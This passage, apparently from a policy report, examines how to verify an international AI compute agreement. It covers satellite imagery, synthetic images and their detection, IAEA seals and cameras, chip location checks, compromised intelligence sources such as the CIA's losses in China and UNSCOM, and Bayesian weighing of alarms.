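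### Synthetic images and misled software

A state could also fabricate satellite images. In *Deep fake geography?* (2021), Bo Zhao and colleagues at the University of Washington trained an image generator on satellite images of Seattle and Beijing, then gave it a street map of Tacoma, a city near Seattle. It produced plausible images of Tacoma's streets lined with buildings like those in Seattle or Beijing. Differences in colour, texture and fine detail still helped to distinguish the fakes from real images.

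Later detectors did well on the same kind of material. *Geo-DefakeHop* (2021), which used the Washington images, reported F1 scores above 95 per cent even after resizing, compression or added noise. (The F1 score combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) *Deepfake Geography* (2025) compared two types of neural network on more than 130,000 real and synthetic images. The vision transformer classified about 95 per cent correctly, and the convolutional network, an older type, about 87 per cent.

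Even 95 per cent accuracy is not enough to settle a dispute between governments. If the detector is equally accurate on real and synthetic images, it would wrongly flag about 500 of every 10,000 genuine pictures as forgeries. The detectors were also tested on generators whose output they had seen in training. Image detectors often do much worse on an unfamiliar generator, and a state would presumably use one of its own. None of these tests used images of data centres.

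A simpler check is to photograph the place again from a different satellite. A forger would then have to corrupt two independent suppliers or physically build the fake scene on the ground. Synthetic images are therefore a bigger danger to open-source analysts, who may receive a picture from an anonymous account, than to a government that operates its own satellites.

Software can also misread a genuine image when the scene contains an adversarial pattern, which is designed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Andrew Du and colleagues printed such patterns, placed them on or near cars, and photographed the cars from above. The patterns significantly reduced the detector's ability to find the cars. However, the team took the photographs from tens of metres up, and they acknowledge that distance, weather and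 changing light make such an attack harder against a satellite.

Some of the same researchers examined software that recognises clouds. Some satellites run it on board and send down only clear images, to save bandwidth. In digital tests, the researchers added a pattern to cloudless scenes, which made the software report clouds. On a real satellite, an error like this could keep the image from reaching the ground, so nobody could go back to it later in the way that Jeremiah's analysts went back to the pictures of Pokhran.

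No one appears to have published a test of this kind on a data-centre classifier like Joshua Clymer's. A person would probably notice a strange pattern on a roof, but classifiers are used to select which images people look at. Monitors can limit the risk by examining a random sample of the rejected images and keeping the raw data.

### Cameras and seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with equipment it must leave in other countries. Its seals and cameras are tamper-evident, which means that someone can break into them but should leave signs of doing so.

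The agency's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Technicians first photograph unique marks on the inside of the cap. An inspector then threads the wire through the lid of a container and later sends the cap back to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, where technicians compare the marks with the photographs. Electronic seals pass light through a loop of optical fibre and record the time of any interruption, so an inspector also learns when somebody opened the container.

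The cameras sit in sealed housings and have batteries in case the power fails. They digitally sign each image by combining it with a secret key to produce a code, which the agency can check with a matching public key. If anybody changes the image, the check fails. Images are also numbered and time-stamped, so the agency can tell if one is missing. However, a signature only proves that the image came from that camera unaltered, so the scene it shows could still have been staged.

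Sometimes the only sign of trouble is a gap in the record. In June 2021 an attack that Iran called sabotage damaged a workshop at Karaj, in Iran, that made centrifuge parts. One of the IAEA's four cameras there was wrecked, and when inspectors examined the remains that September, its storage medium was missing. The gap gave the agency a reason to ask questions, but inspectors could not tell from it what had happened in front of the camera. A year after the attack, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras from its nuclear sites, and the IAEA lost its continuous record of centrifuge production.

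### Carrying this over to AI sites

The cameras that Scher and Thiergart would use to track declared chips require no new technology, but the host state must let inspectors in.

Seals would be harder to use on a computing cluster than on a container of spent nuclear fuel, which can stay closed for years, because technicians have to keep opening the cluster for repairs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty chips in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 17 such faults a day. Inspectors could not investigate every broken seal on that scale. To tell repairs from theft, they would have to record serial numbers and insist on seeing the failed chips.

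Gaps in the record also matter more at data centres than at nuclear sites. Inspectors can measure nuclear material again after a gap and work out whether any is missing. At a large data centre, a state could use a gap of a few days to train a forbidden model and copy it elsewhere, leaving every chip in place. A camera pointed at the door would not detect the training run even without a gap, so the monitor also needs trustworthy evidence of what the chips computed.

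The network taps and power sensors that Baker and colleagues propose would supply the raw data. A separate, physically protected set of computers would rerun parts of the declared work to see whether it gave the declared results. They would then check that all the declared work added up to what the sensors had measured. A state that falsified its logs would have to invent work that was reproducible and matched the power readings.

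The host will worry that a network tap leaks its models, and the monitor will worry that the host has built a back door into the tap. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the devices. One way is to build several copies and let each side choose some at random to take apart.

Much of this has yet to be built. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version of a secure processor attached to an AI chip could probably be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing hardware. Its enclosure might destroy the chip if it detected tampering, which is stronger protection than a seal that only leaves evidence. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable network taps, tamper-proof server enclosures and tests for falsified code among unsolved problems.

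### Chips that report their location

Location reports from the chips themselves would save inspectors many visits. A server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures how long the exchange took:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is within about 500 kilometres, or 750 if the signals travelled by radio at the speed of light. A reply through fibre from Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Somebody can make a chip appear farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but cannot make it appear nearer, because the reply cannot arrive sooner than physics allows.

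The private key is the weak point. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location, because a computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shanghai. Random inspections would help expose this, since the inspector could ask to see the chip that had just replied. Replies from two places using the same key would be another sign. It is harder to interpret a chip that stops replying, because it may have been stolen or may have failed.

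Response times also show only which region a chip is in. Operators may welcome that, since they need not reveal their exact sites, but a monitor could not tell a declared data hall from an undeclared one across the road. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip is in, partly by measuring response times. The software was meant for customers who want to keep track of their own chips, whereas treaty monitors would have to assume that the owner is trying to defeat it.

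### Interference with satellites

A state that cannot reach a rival's satellite data can try to stop the satellite from collecting it. The two SALT I agreements of 1972, one on missile defences and the other on offensive missiles, addressed this. In both, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification, though neither had to change its existing construction practices. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, also banned encrypting missile-test data when this would impede verification.

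Later treaties repeated the main promise, and some also required the monitored country to help. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of shelters at certain missile bases and leave the launchers in view for 12 hours. An AI agreement could similarly let a monitor ask for cooling equipment to be uncovered.

The old wording would leave some difficult cases. An ordinary roof over a data hall is normal construction, while camouflage netting over the cooling towers is fairly clearly concealment. Piping heat into a lake could be either, because water cooling can also save money. An empty decoy hall does not conceal anything by itself, so an AI agreement would do better to ban deliberate deception explicitly.

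No such clause binds the United States and China. China was never a party to the American–Soviet treaties or to their successor, New START, which expired in February 2026. Both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which contains a similar clause, but neither has ratified it and it is not in force. In 2006 the head of the American agency that operates spy satellites confirmed that a Chinese laser had illuminated one of them, but said it had not materially damaged the satellite's ability to collect information. The laser's purpose was unclear. Repeated interference over one site would be easier to interpret, and would give the monitor a good reason to look at that site by other means.

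### When companies withhold images

In 2026, analysts outside government lost access to many of the commercial satellite images they depend on, although nobody had tampered with the satellites. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the Californian company Planet Labs delayed its images of the Middle East by 96 hours, and on 10 March extended the delay to two weeks. Vantor, the other major American supplier, was also delaying or blocking images, according to *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026).

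On 4 April Planet said it would withhold satellite images of the Middle East indefinitely because the US government had asked all suppliers to do so, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026) says the policy covered images taken since 9 March and allowed exceptions case by case. The area included all of Iran, the Gulf states and existing conflict zones. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post (2026), Planet described the government's request as voluntary, but American law allows the government to impose restrictions on national security or foreign policy grounds. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that no region this large seemed to have been restricted before.

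SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reports that Planet had restored access by early July. But in November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) relayed a New York Times report of new government pressure on the companies. By 2 December, the companies were limiting access to Middle East images and the House Intelligence Committee had asked for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). It is unclear whether the companies had reimposed the restrictions or never fully lifted them.

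The free European images were affected too. The investigative group Bellingcat found that since late March some Sentinel images of Israel, Gaza and nearby areas had appeared about 24 hours late. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed in November that it restricts some images, without saying where.

The restricted area included the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna is building its data centre at Ajman. Delaying images by a day or two weeks makes little difference to an analyst following an AI project that takes two years, but an indefinite restriction could hide the months in which the foundations and cooling equipment are visible. A missing image would be no evidence against the Emirates, because the decision to restrict images was made in the United States.

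The American government still has its own satellites, so the loss falls mainly on researchers, journalists and smaller states, who might otherwise check an American accusation independently. Kevin O'Connell, whom NEWSru.co.il identifies as head of the Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that Chinese suppliers could fill part of the gap. But in a dispute between the United States and China, images from either country's companies would come from an interested party. The joint secretariat in the reference agreement could reduce dependence on these companies by signing contracts with suppliers in several other countries, and by requiring both parties to leave commercial images of data centres on sale.

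## Compromised agents, networks and inspection bodies

Inspectors can seal a camera and number its images to reveal tampering, but they have no similar safeguard for a human source, whose reports may look the same after a security service takes control of him. The networks and inspection bodies that handle such reports can also be compromised without visible signs, which would affect many more reports.

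### Four conditions

Source compromise covers four conditions, which affect a monitor's warnings differently.

| Condition | What the monitor receives | True positives | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The watched state exposes a source, who is lost | Nothing | Fewer | Little change | More |
| The state leaves a source in place and feeds him | A mixture of truth and falsehood that the state chooses | Only those the state allows | More, if the state wants to provoke useless inspections | More, if it wants to look compliant |
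| The source has worked for the state from the start | The same mixture, with no earlier honest reports to fall back on | Only those the state allows | As above | As above |
| The state can read the channel | Reports that may be entirely honest | Still correct, but the state can clear the site before inspectors arrive | Little change, though a correct alarm may look false | More, as the state learns what to hide |

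When a monitor loses a source, it notices that the reports have stopped, but its analysts may still treat the absence of bad news as reassuring. A source that is being fed false information is worse, because the monitor keeps receiving reports and has no obvious reason to doubt them.

A "dangle" is a person who volunteers to a rival intelligence service on his own service's orders. A source who works for the other side can build trust by passing on accurate information. Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard in wartime London, worked for the British while German intelligence believed he was its agent. On the morning of the Normandy landings in June 1944, he sent the Germans an accurate warning, too late for them to use. Three days later he told them that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. An engineer controlled by the other side could similarly reveal a small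 undeclared cluster, then falsely claim that the large hall next door is a cryptocurrency mine.

A state that can read an agent's messages can discredit him even if he is honest and his report is true. If he writes that a warehouse holds 5,000 undeclared chips, the state may move them before inspectors arrive. The inspectors may then record a false alarm and stop trusting a good source. The state can also use the messages to identify him, then arrest him or start feeding him false information.

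### The CIA's losses in China

Over about two years from late 2010, Chinese authorities dismantled the CIA's network of agents in the country. *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (DW, 2017) cites a New York Times report that China had killed or imprisoned as many as 20 sources. *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (Foreign Policy, 2018) put the number executed at around 30, including people close to the agents. *Statement on the fatal flaws* (Citizen Lab, 2022) notes that Yahoo News reported more than two dozen deaths in 2011 and 2012. The journalist Zach Dorfman worked on both the Foreign Policy and Yahoo News stories, so their figures are not fully independent. The New York Times and Foreign Policy both relied on unnamed officials, and the CIA declined to comment to Foreign Policy. The loss of the network is well attested, but the number of deaths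 is approximate.

The cause is still in dispute. Many in the CIA suspected a mole, and their main suspect was Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former case officer who left in 2007. According to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Espionage*, two Chinese intelligence officers approached him in April 2010 with a gift of $100,000 and a promise to look after him for life. They began sending him requests for information in May, and he deposited hundreds of thousands of dollars over the next three and a half years.

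When the FBI searched Lee's hotel room in Honolulu in 2012, it found notebooks with the true names of at least eight CIA sources he had handled himself, according to *Ex-C.I.A. Officer Sentenced to 19 Years in Chinese Espionage Conspiracy* (Montague, 2019). The FBI passed up a chance to arrest him in 2013, apparently hoping that he would lead it to an explanation. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2019 and was sentenced to 19 years in prison, but lawyers on both sides conceded that there was no direct evidence that he had given China any of the classified information he held. NBC Miami's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to 19 Years for Conspiring With Chinese Spies* reported that the Justice Department considered it "all but certain" that he had, while his lawyer called this conjecture.

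The other suspected cause is the CIA's communications system. According to Foreign Policy, a case officer was supposed to give a new agent a temporary, encrypted program to use on an ordinary computer, in case the agent turned out to be a double agent. Vetted agents used a separate main system, so that China would learn nothing about them if it got hold of the temporary program.

The separation failed because a technical error connected the temporary system to the main one. In tests, the FBI and the NSA found that an expert with access to the temporary system could get into the main one. Some digital links pointed to parts of the CIA's own website. The CIA had brought the system from the Middle East, where governments watched the internet less closely, and former officials thought the agency had underestimated China. It is unclear how the Chinese first got in. They may have sent a double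 agent, seized an agent's computer or noticed odd patterns in internet traffic.

Neither explanation covers all the losses. Former officials argued that Lee could not have known who all the agents were because the CIA restricts such information so tightly. His notebooks show that he did know some, but they mostly concerned his work before 2004, so he does not explain well the loss of anyone the CIA recruited after he left. A breach of the communications system would explain how China moved so fast and so accurately, yet some of the exposed agents did not actively use the system. China could have found them by following known agents to their meetings with case officers. The CIA and FBI investigators also considered careless fieldwork, and concluded that a combination of events had destroyed the network. That is the most plausible account, although the public evidence doesn't show how much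 each cause contributed.

Iran compromised a similar CIA system between 2009 and 2013, partly by using Google to find the websites that concealed the messages, according to Axios' *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google* (2018). It is unclear whether Iran and China worked together. John Reidy, a contractor, had identified the weakness years earlier, but nobody acted on his report, and he lost his job in 2011, according to the National Security Archive (2018). One flaw in shared software can therefore endanger sources in several countries.

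### What the losses did to later collection

The CIA got some agents out of China and gave others cash to help them flee. Its officers there went back to older methods, such as secret face-to-face meetings with sources, which take more time and carry their own risks. At Lee's sentencing, a prosecutor pointed out that people are harder to recruit if they believe the agency can't protect them.

Rebuilding the CIA's network in China took years. *CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video* (Cohen, 2026) reports that American officials now speak of progress. In February 2026 the agency released a Mandarin-language video aimed at disillusioned military officers. An official claimed that earlier videos had produced new sources, but the agency gave no figures. The agency's official told CBS News that more people with knowledge of China were volunteering through its site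 on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides users' locations (*CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*).

More volunteers do not necessarily mean more good sources. Mulligan, the former case officer, writes that most "walk-ins" (people who approach an intelligence service uninvited) are dangles, fabricators or otherwise unhelpful, although some of the best agents began this way. China can watch the same videos and send its own volunteers.

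For those monitoring AI, the length of the gap in reporting matters most. If an American agent network inside Chinese laboratories collapsed and took even three years to rebuild, China could build a large data centre and finish many training runs in that time. The lack of reports from agents during those years would not be evidence of compliance.

### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts. The United States used the commission to collect intelligence in two ways, and UNSCOM had approved only one of them.

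Scott Ritter, an American inspector, proposed that inspectors carry radio scanners supplied by Israeli intelligence, and UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved the operation in 1996. Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman described it in a January 1999 article in The Washington Post, which Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. The scanners picked up the coded radio traffic of the security forces hiding weapons, including warnings to sites that inspectors were coming. The recordings had to be decoded abroad and came back too late to help with a particular visit, but they showed Iraq's methods of concealment.

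In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that relayed the traffic to the NSA. Only UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see the results. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA returned partial ones. American officials said they passed on everything relevant, but UNSCOM had no way to check. UNSCOM's staff became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect raw material at NSA headquarters.

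The other operation was hidden from UNSCOM itself, according to Gellman (1999), who relied on documents and unnamed American officials. UNSCOM's cameras monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites. In 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the images to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave links, which carried military traffic mostly unrelated to forbidden weapons. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American colonel, clashed with the lead engineer over how little the engineer disclosed, and Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

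In this case, one of the monitoring states had secretly used the inspection body for its own purposes. Iraq had not taken control of anything, so the case does not fit the definition of source compromise used so far. The cameras could still send accurate pictures, but Iraq now had a reason to object to them.

Iraq was also spying on the inspectors, according to an unnamed Iraqi intelligence officer cited in an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004). He said that his office had intercepted their communications and recruited informants among them in Baghdad, Bahrain and New York. If he was telling the truth, Iraq had compromised both UNSCOM's communications and its staff while the Americans were using its relay stations.

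### The defence and the damage

*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials described the intelligence they received as a by-product of the inspections. This is a reasonable defence of the approved operation, because the forces that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted frequencies for both, so nobody could listen to one activity without hearing the other. Ekeus had told members of the Security Council about this overlap in early 1997.

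The by-product argument does not justify the hidden antennas, which targeted regular army units. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in troop rotations. Officials who knew of the operation justified it differently. They said they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but judged the stakes in Iraq high and discovery unlikely. They also did not want to depend on a multinational body for access to Iraqi communications. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny the operation, and its spokesman argued that Iraq was unique because other arms control arrangements are voluntary.

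Ekeus doubted the story. He said Iraqi technicians were constantly taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong. Butler denied knowing of any such operation, but privately said that if the reports were true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

The revelations made it harder to send the inspectors back to Iraq, which had already barred them after American and British air strikes in December 1998. Iraq had claimed for years that hostile governments were using UNSCOM to spy, and Washington had dismissed this as propaganda. The Inter Press Service judged that the reports had badly damaged the inspectors' credibility and that the United States and Britain could no longer push for a return to the old arrangement. According to the Arms Control Association, however, Iraq's formal condition for discussing the monitors' return was that sanctions be lifted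 first.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, in December 1999, but inspections did not resume until November 2002. The British Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* records Ekeus's later complaint that the Council had dissolved what was arguably the most successful inspection regime in disarmament history. Sanctions, the air strikes and divisions in the Council contributed to the delay. The delay did considerable harm, because American agencies received and circulated most of Curveball's fabricated reports while no UN inspector was in Iraq to visit the site he described.

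### Checking a source

A monitor can limit the harm a source could do before it knows whether the source can be trusted. The CIA's temporary communications system was meant to do this, a sound idea carried out with flawed software. A new source should not learn who the other sources are, which sites the monitor suspects or what it already knows about them.

The monitor can then test the source's knowledge without his realising it. Suppose an engineer claims to work at an undeclared data centre, and thermal images show that the site went cold for two days in March. An interviewer can ask what he did that month, without mentioning the shutdown. A real employee would probably remember the shutdown, but someone who had invented the job would probably leave it out.

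A controlled agent could pass this test, because the security service that controls him also knows about the shutdown and can let him describe it. To expose him, the monitor needs to ask for something the state would not want to reveal, such as the location of another hidden site that inspectors can visit. Even a correct answer would not prove that he is genuine, since a state might give up a site with 1,000 chips to protect one with 100,000.

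A monitor can test a suspect channel by sending false information through it. The monitor sends a message on that channel about a planned visit to one site, and a message on another channel that names a different site. If trucks leave only the first site the night before the supposed visit, the state may be reading the suspect channel. The timing could also be a coincidence, so the monitor would have to repeat the test with other sites.

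Reports that fit expectations too well deserve suspicion. Somebody who works in an organisation hears rumours, misunderstands things and notices details that nobody asked about. A source who answers every question neatly and never surprises the analysts may be telling them what they want to hear. Mulligan points out that a fabricator could even use AI to tailor his reports to the case officer's personality and usual questions. But a report can also match expectations because the expectations are right, so a close match is only a reason to investigate further.

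Comparing channels is a stronger check if they really are independent. Two agents who have never met are not independent if both use the same compromised software, and a satellite image adds little if analysts interpret it according to what an agent has told them. Mulligan suggests using AI-controlled drones to check that agents work where they claim to and meet the people they claim to meet. This would test part of an agent's story without relying on his word, but if a security service noticed the drone, the drone could lead the service to the agent.

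When a monitor discovers a compromise, it has to review its old reports and, above all, establish when the compromise began. Reports from before that date keep their value, but later reports and every assessment that relied on them need fresh support. The date may be hard to determine. In the China case, Lee began receiving requests in May 2010, but nobody has publicly established when the communications system was breached. When the date is uncertain, reviewers should start from the earliest plausible one. They should also reconsider any honest source they rejected for contradicting the compromised one.

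### Staffing an AI inspectorate

The reference agreement would give a joint technical secretariat access to the records, and sometimes the buildings, of both countries' AI developers. An inspector there could learn far more of commercial and military value than a camera relay in the Iraqi desert could pick up. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that information held by Chinese AI and chip companies could count as intelligence for his agency, according to the Chinese state commentary *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (Global Times, 2026). China would therefore have grounds to suspect American inspectors before any arrived. American officials accuse China of working tirelessly to recruit current and former US employees, according to The Straits Times' *CIA makes new push to recruit Chinese military officers as informants*.

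UNMOVIC offers one model for staffing. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reported that a UN panel had recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. According to the Mail & Guardian, UNMOVIC's 270 staff came from 44 countries, about three times as many countries as UNSCOM had drawn on. Only a quarter of the staff had worked for UNSCOM, and 10 per cent were American. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, still told Iraq's foreign minister that he could never guarantee it had no infiltrators, though he promised to dismiss any spies immediately.

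An AI secretariat would find this model harder to follow, because many of the people who understand large training runs work for American or Chinese companies. It could hire engineers from other countries, but training enough of them might take years. American and Chinese inspectors could work in mixed teams and watch each other, but both governments would then have a representative on every visit.

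Reserving a senior post for one country's national can also be enough to undermine an otherwise neutral staff. The United States had held UNSCOM's deputy chairmanship throughout, and Duelfer recalled in a United Nations interview that this arrangement came into question in 1997, when Iraq was complaining about the number of "Anglo-Saxons". Gellman's sources said that the CIA had told Duelfer about the hidden antennas so that he could keep headquarters staff from interfering. Duelfer did not respond to Gellman's calls.

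Equipment needs the same care as people. Baker and colleagues propose letting each side take apart randomly chosen copies of a monitoring device before installation. That check can't catch later changes, and at the Iraqi relay stations the American engineers came back repeatedly for "maintenance". If Gellman's account is right, the Iraqis had possession of the stations and still missed the antennas, or at least did not expose them. An AI secretariat should therefore have its own mixed teams install and repair its network taps, and inspect the taps again after every repair.

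### Who reads the data, and who sends tips

After the UNSCOM affair, the UN panel wrote that the relationship with intelligence providers "should be one-way only" (quoted by the Acronym Institute). Governments could send tips to the inspectors but would get nothing back. According to Powell (2004), in *Seeking the Truth*, Blix defended the rule. He thought Saddam had valid reason to fear that inspectors would pass on the locations of conventional weapons, which foreign militaries could then bomb.

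The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies nuclear proliferation, thought a strict one-way rule would be a mistake. Inspectors who found suspicious equipment had routinely asked the supplier's country about it, and governments had used the inspectors' findings to prosecute companies that broke export laws. The objection applies strongly to AI, because inspectors who find undeclared chips need to send the serial numbers to Nvidia or another manufacturer to learn who bought them. A sensible compromise would allow such narrow questions and let both parties see a record of each one, while keeping models, code and training data inside the monitored site.

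The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives national intelligence agencies a much larger role. A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate verification. Intelligence and police agencies would help locate existing chips, and the agreement would explicitly support the two countries' own efforts to verify compliance. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

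This has an advantage over UNSCOM, because each government could check the other without having to trust the joint body completely. But either side would find it harder to portray the inspectors as separate from the spies. The agreement could reduce this problem by letting intelligence agencies suggest where to look but barring them from choosing inspectors, maintaining equipment or receiving raw data.

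Tips sent to the secretariat can also be misleading. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix told the Security Council in February 2003 that inspectors in a society as closed as Iraq's needed information from defectors and intelligence agencies, but had to analyse it critically. A government that sends a tip will usually hide its source, so the secretariat can't easily tell whether the source is a double agent. Two governments might also pass on reports from the same person, whom the secretariat would then count as two sources. It could ask each government whether its information comes from a person, an intercept or an image, and whether another service supplied it, without asking for a name.

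## Working out how likely an alarm is to be true

An alarm from a good sensor can still be much more likely to be false than true, because innocent sites far outnumber covert ones. In an invented example, a monitor has a list of 1,000 candidate sites, exactly one of which is covert. Its sensor flags 90 per cent of covert sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent ones. It will probably flag the covert site, along with about 50 of the 999 innocent ones, so a flagged site has only about a 1.8 per cent chance of being covert.

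Bayes' rule gives the same answer and makes it easy to add more evidence. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so one covert site in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. The sensor's likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 5 = 18. A flag multiplies the odds by 18, making them 18 to 999, so the probability that the site is covert is 18 ÷ (18 + 999), or 1.8 per cent.

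Suppose an engineer also names the flagged site. Sources like him report 60 per cent of real breaches and 3 per cent of innocent sites, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. The odds of a breach rise to 360 to 999, a probability of about 26 per cent. A third source, equally good and independent of the other two, raises the probability to about 88 per cent. Even then, a government that accused the site's owner would have about a one in eight chance of being wrong.

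The same rule applies when the sensor does not flag a site. It misses 10 per cent of covert sites and correctly passes 95 per cent of innocent ones, so the likelihood ratio is 10 ÷ 95, or about 0.1. The chance that an unflagged site is covert falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. This offers limited reassurance, because researchers usually measure detection rates on data centres that nobody is hiding. If concealment cut the sensor's detection rate from 90 to 30 per cent, the likelihood ratio for an unflagged site would be about 0.74, so a clean result would lower the odds by only about a quarter.

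### Choosing a base rate

The probability that an alarm is true depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of sites that are covert. In the table, only this share changes, and the three sources stay the same.

| Covert sites on the list | After the sensor | After a second source | After a third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 26% | 88% |
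| 1 in 100 | 15% | 78% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 98% | More than 99% |

There is no AI agreement yet, so there is no record of how often states break one. A monitor has to estimate the base rate from what a state would gain by cheating and how likely it would be to get away with it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, illustrates this with a frozen river that neither side may cross, where somebody finds marks on the ice. The marks probably have another cause if the ice was thin, the water was deep and there was nothing worth having on the far bank. They are much more suspicious if the ice was thick and there was something valuable on the other side.

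Analysts can set the base rate too low, as American analysts in effect did for India before its 1998 nuclear tests, or too high, as they did for Iraq before the 2003 war.

A monitor can also easily count the same evidence twice. If a site is on the list because of its steady power load, the monitor has already used the load in choosing the base rate and can't use it again to raise the odds. The base rate also depends on the length of the list. If the monitor adds 9,000 warehouses to the 1,000 candidates and there is still only one covert site among them, the base rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which is the first row of the table.

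Two governments can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether an alarm is true. After two sources flag a site, a government that started from a 1 in 10,000 chance that the site was covert will think it is almost certainly innocent, while one that started from 1 in 100 will think it is probably covert. The joint secretariat could try to get both sides to agree on how often each method flags innocent sites, which they can test together on sites they both know. Collecting better images of the same kind would not settle the disagreement.

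### Sources that repeat each other

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each source adds evidence that the others have not supplied. If the third source in the example heard the story from the engineer, he would repeat it whether or not it was true. His report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 26 per cent.

Often the monitor won't know. Suppose there is an even chance that the third source simply repeats the engineer, and an even chance that he has his own information. Once the engineer has named a covert site, the third source will name it too with probability

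½ × 100% + ½ × 60% = 80%.

If the site is innocent, the probability is ½ × 100% + ½ × 3% = 51.5%. The likelihood ratio is then 80 ÷ 51.5, or about 1.6 instead of 20, and the probability that the site is covert rises only from 26 to 36 per cent. An even chance of copying therefore removes most of the value of the extra source. Finding out where a source got his information is usually more useful than looking for a fourth person who says the same thing.

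A source who may be under the other side's control loses value in a similar way. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a security service controls the engineer and makes him report half of all sites, covert or not. Then

chance of a report if the site is covert = 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%,

chance of a report if it is innocent = 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.7%.

His likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 7.7. Nearly all of the fall comes from the second line, because an honest engineer names innocent sites so rarely that the small chance of control more than doubles the rate of false naming. Given the evidence from both the sensor and the engineer, the probability that the site is covert is 12 per cent instead of 26. The likelihood ratio would still be about 17 if the chance of control were 1 per cent, but only 3.3 if it were 30 per cent.

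The possibility of control also limits how strong the evidence from any single source can be. An honest source who never made a mistake would have an infinite likelihood ratio. With a 10 per cent chance of control on the same terms, the ratio drops to 95 ÷ 5 = 19. More detail from the same person can't raise that limit unless it makes control less likely, which is why the tests of a source described in the previous section matter so much.

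A real security service would tell its agent to keep quiet about the covert site and name innocent ones, rather than report at random. In this example, that makes little difference to the likelihood ratio of his reports, which would be 7.0. The greater danger is that the same service controls two sources, because the monitor would then multiply two ratios that both depend on the same unnoticed failure.

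### Where to set the alarm

Most sensors and classifiers give a score rather than a plain yes or no, and somebody decides how high the score must be to count as an alarm. The next table shows three thresholds for the 1,000 sites, again with invented figures.

| Setting | Covert sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | False alarms among 999 innocent sites | Chance that a flagged site is covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
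| Strict | 60% | 0.5% | 5 | 11% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 50 | 1.8% |
| Loose | 99% | 20% | 200 | 0.5% |

Moving from medium to loose raises the chance of catching the covert site from 90 to 99 per cent, but gives the monitor 150 more innocent sites to deal with. Moving to strict removes most of the false alarms, but the monitor then misses the covert site 40 per cent of the time.

The best setting depends on what a mistake would cost. If *F* is the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* is the cost of failing to act on a real breach, then acting makes sense when

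probability of a breach > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

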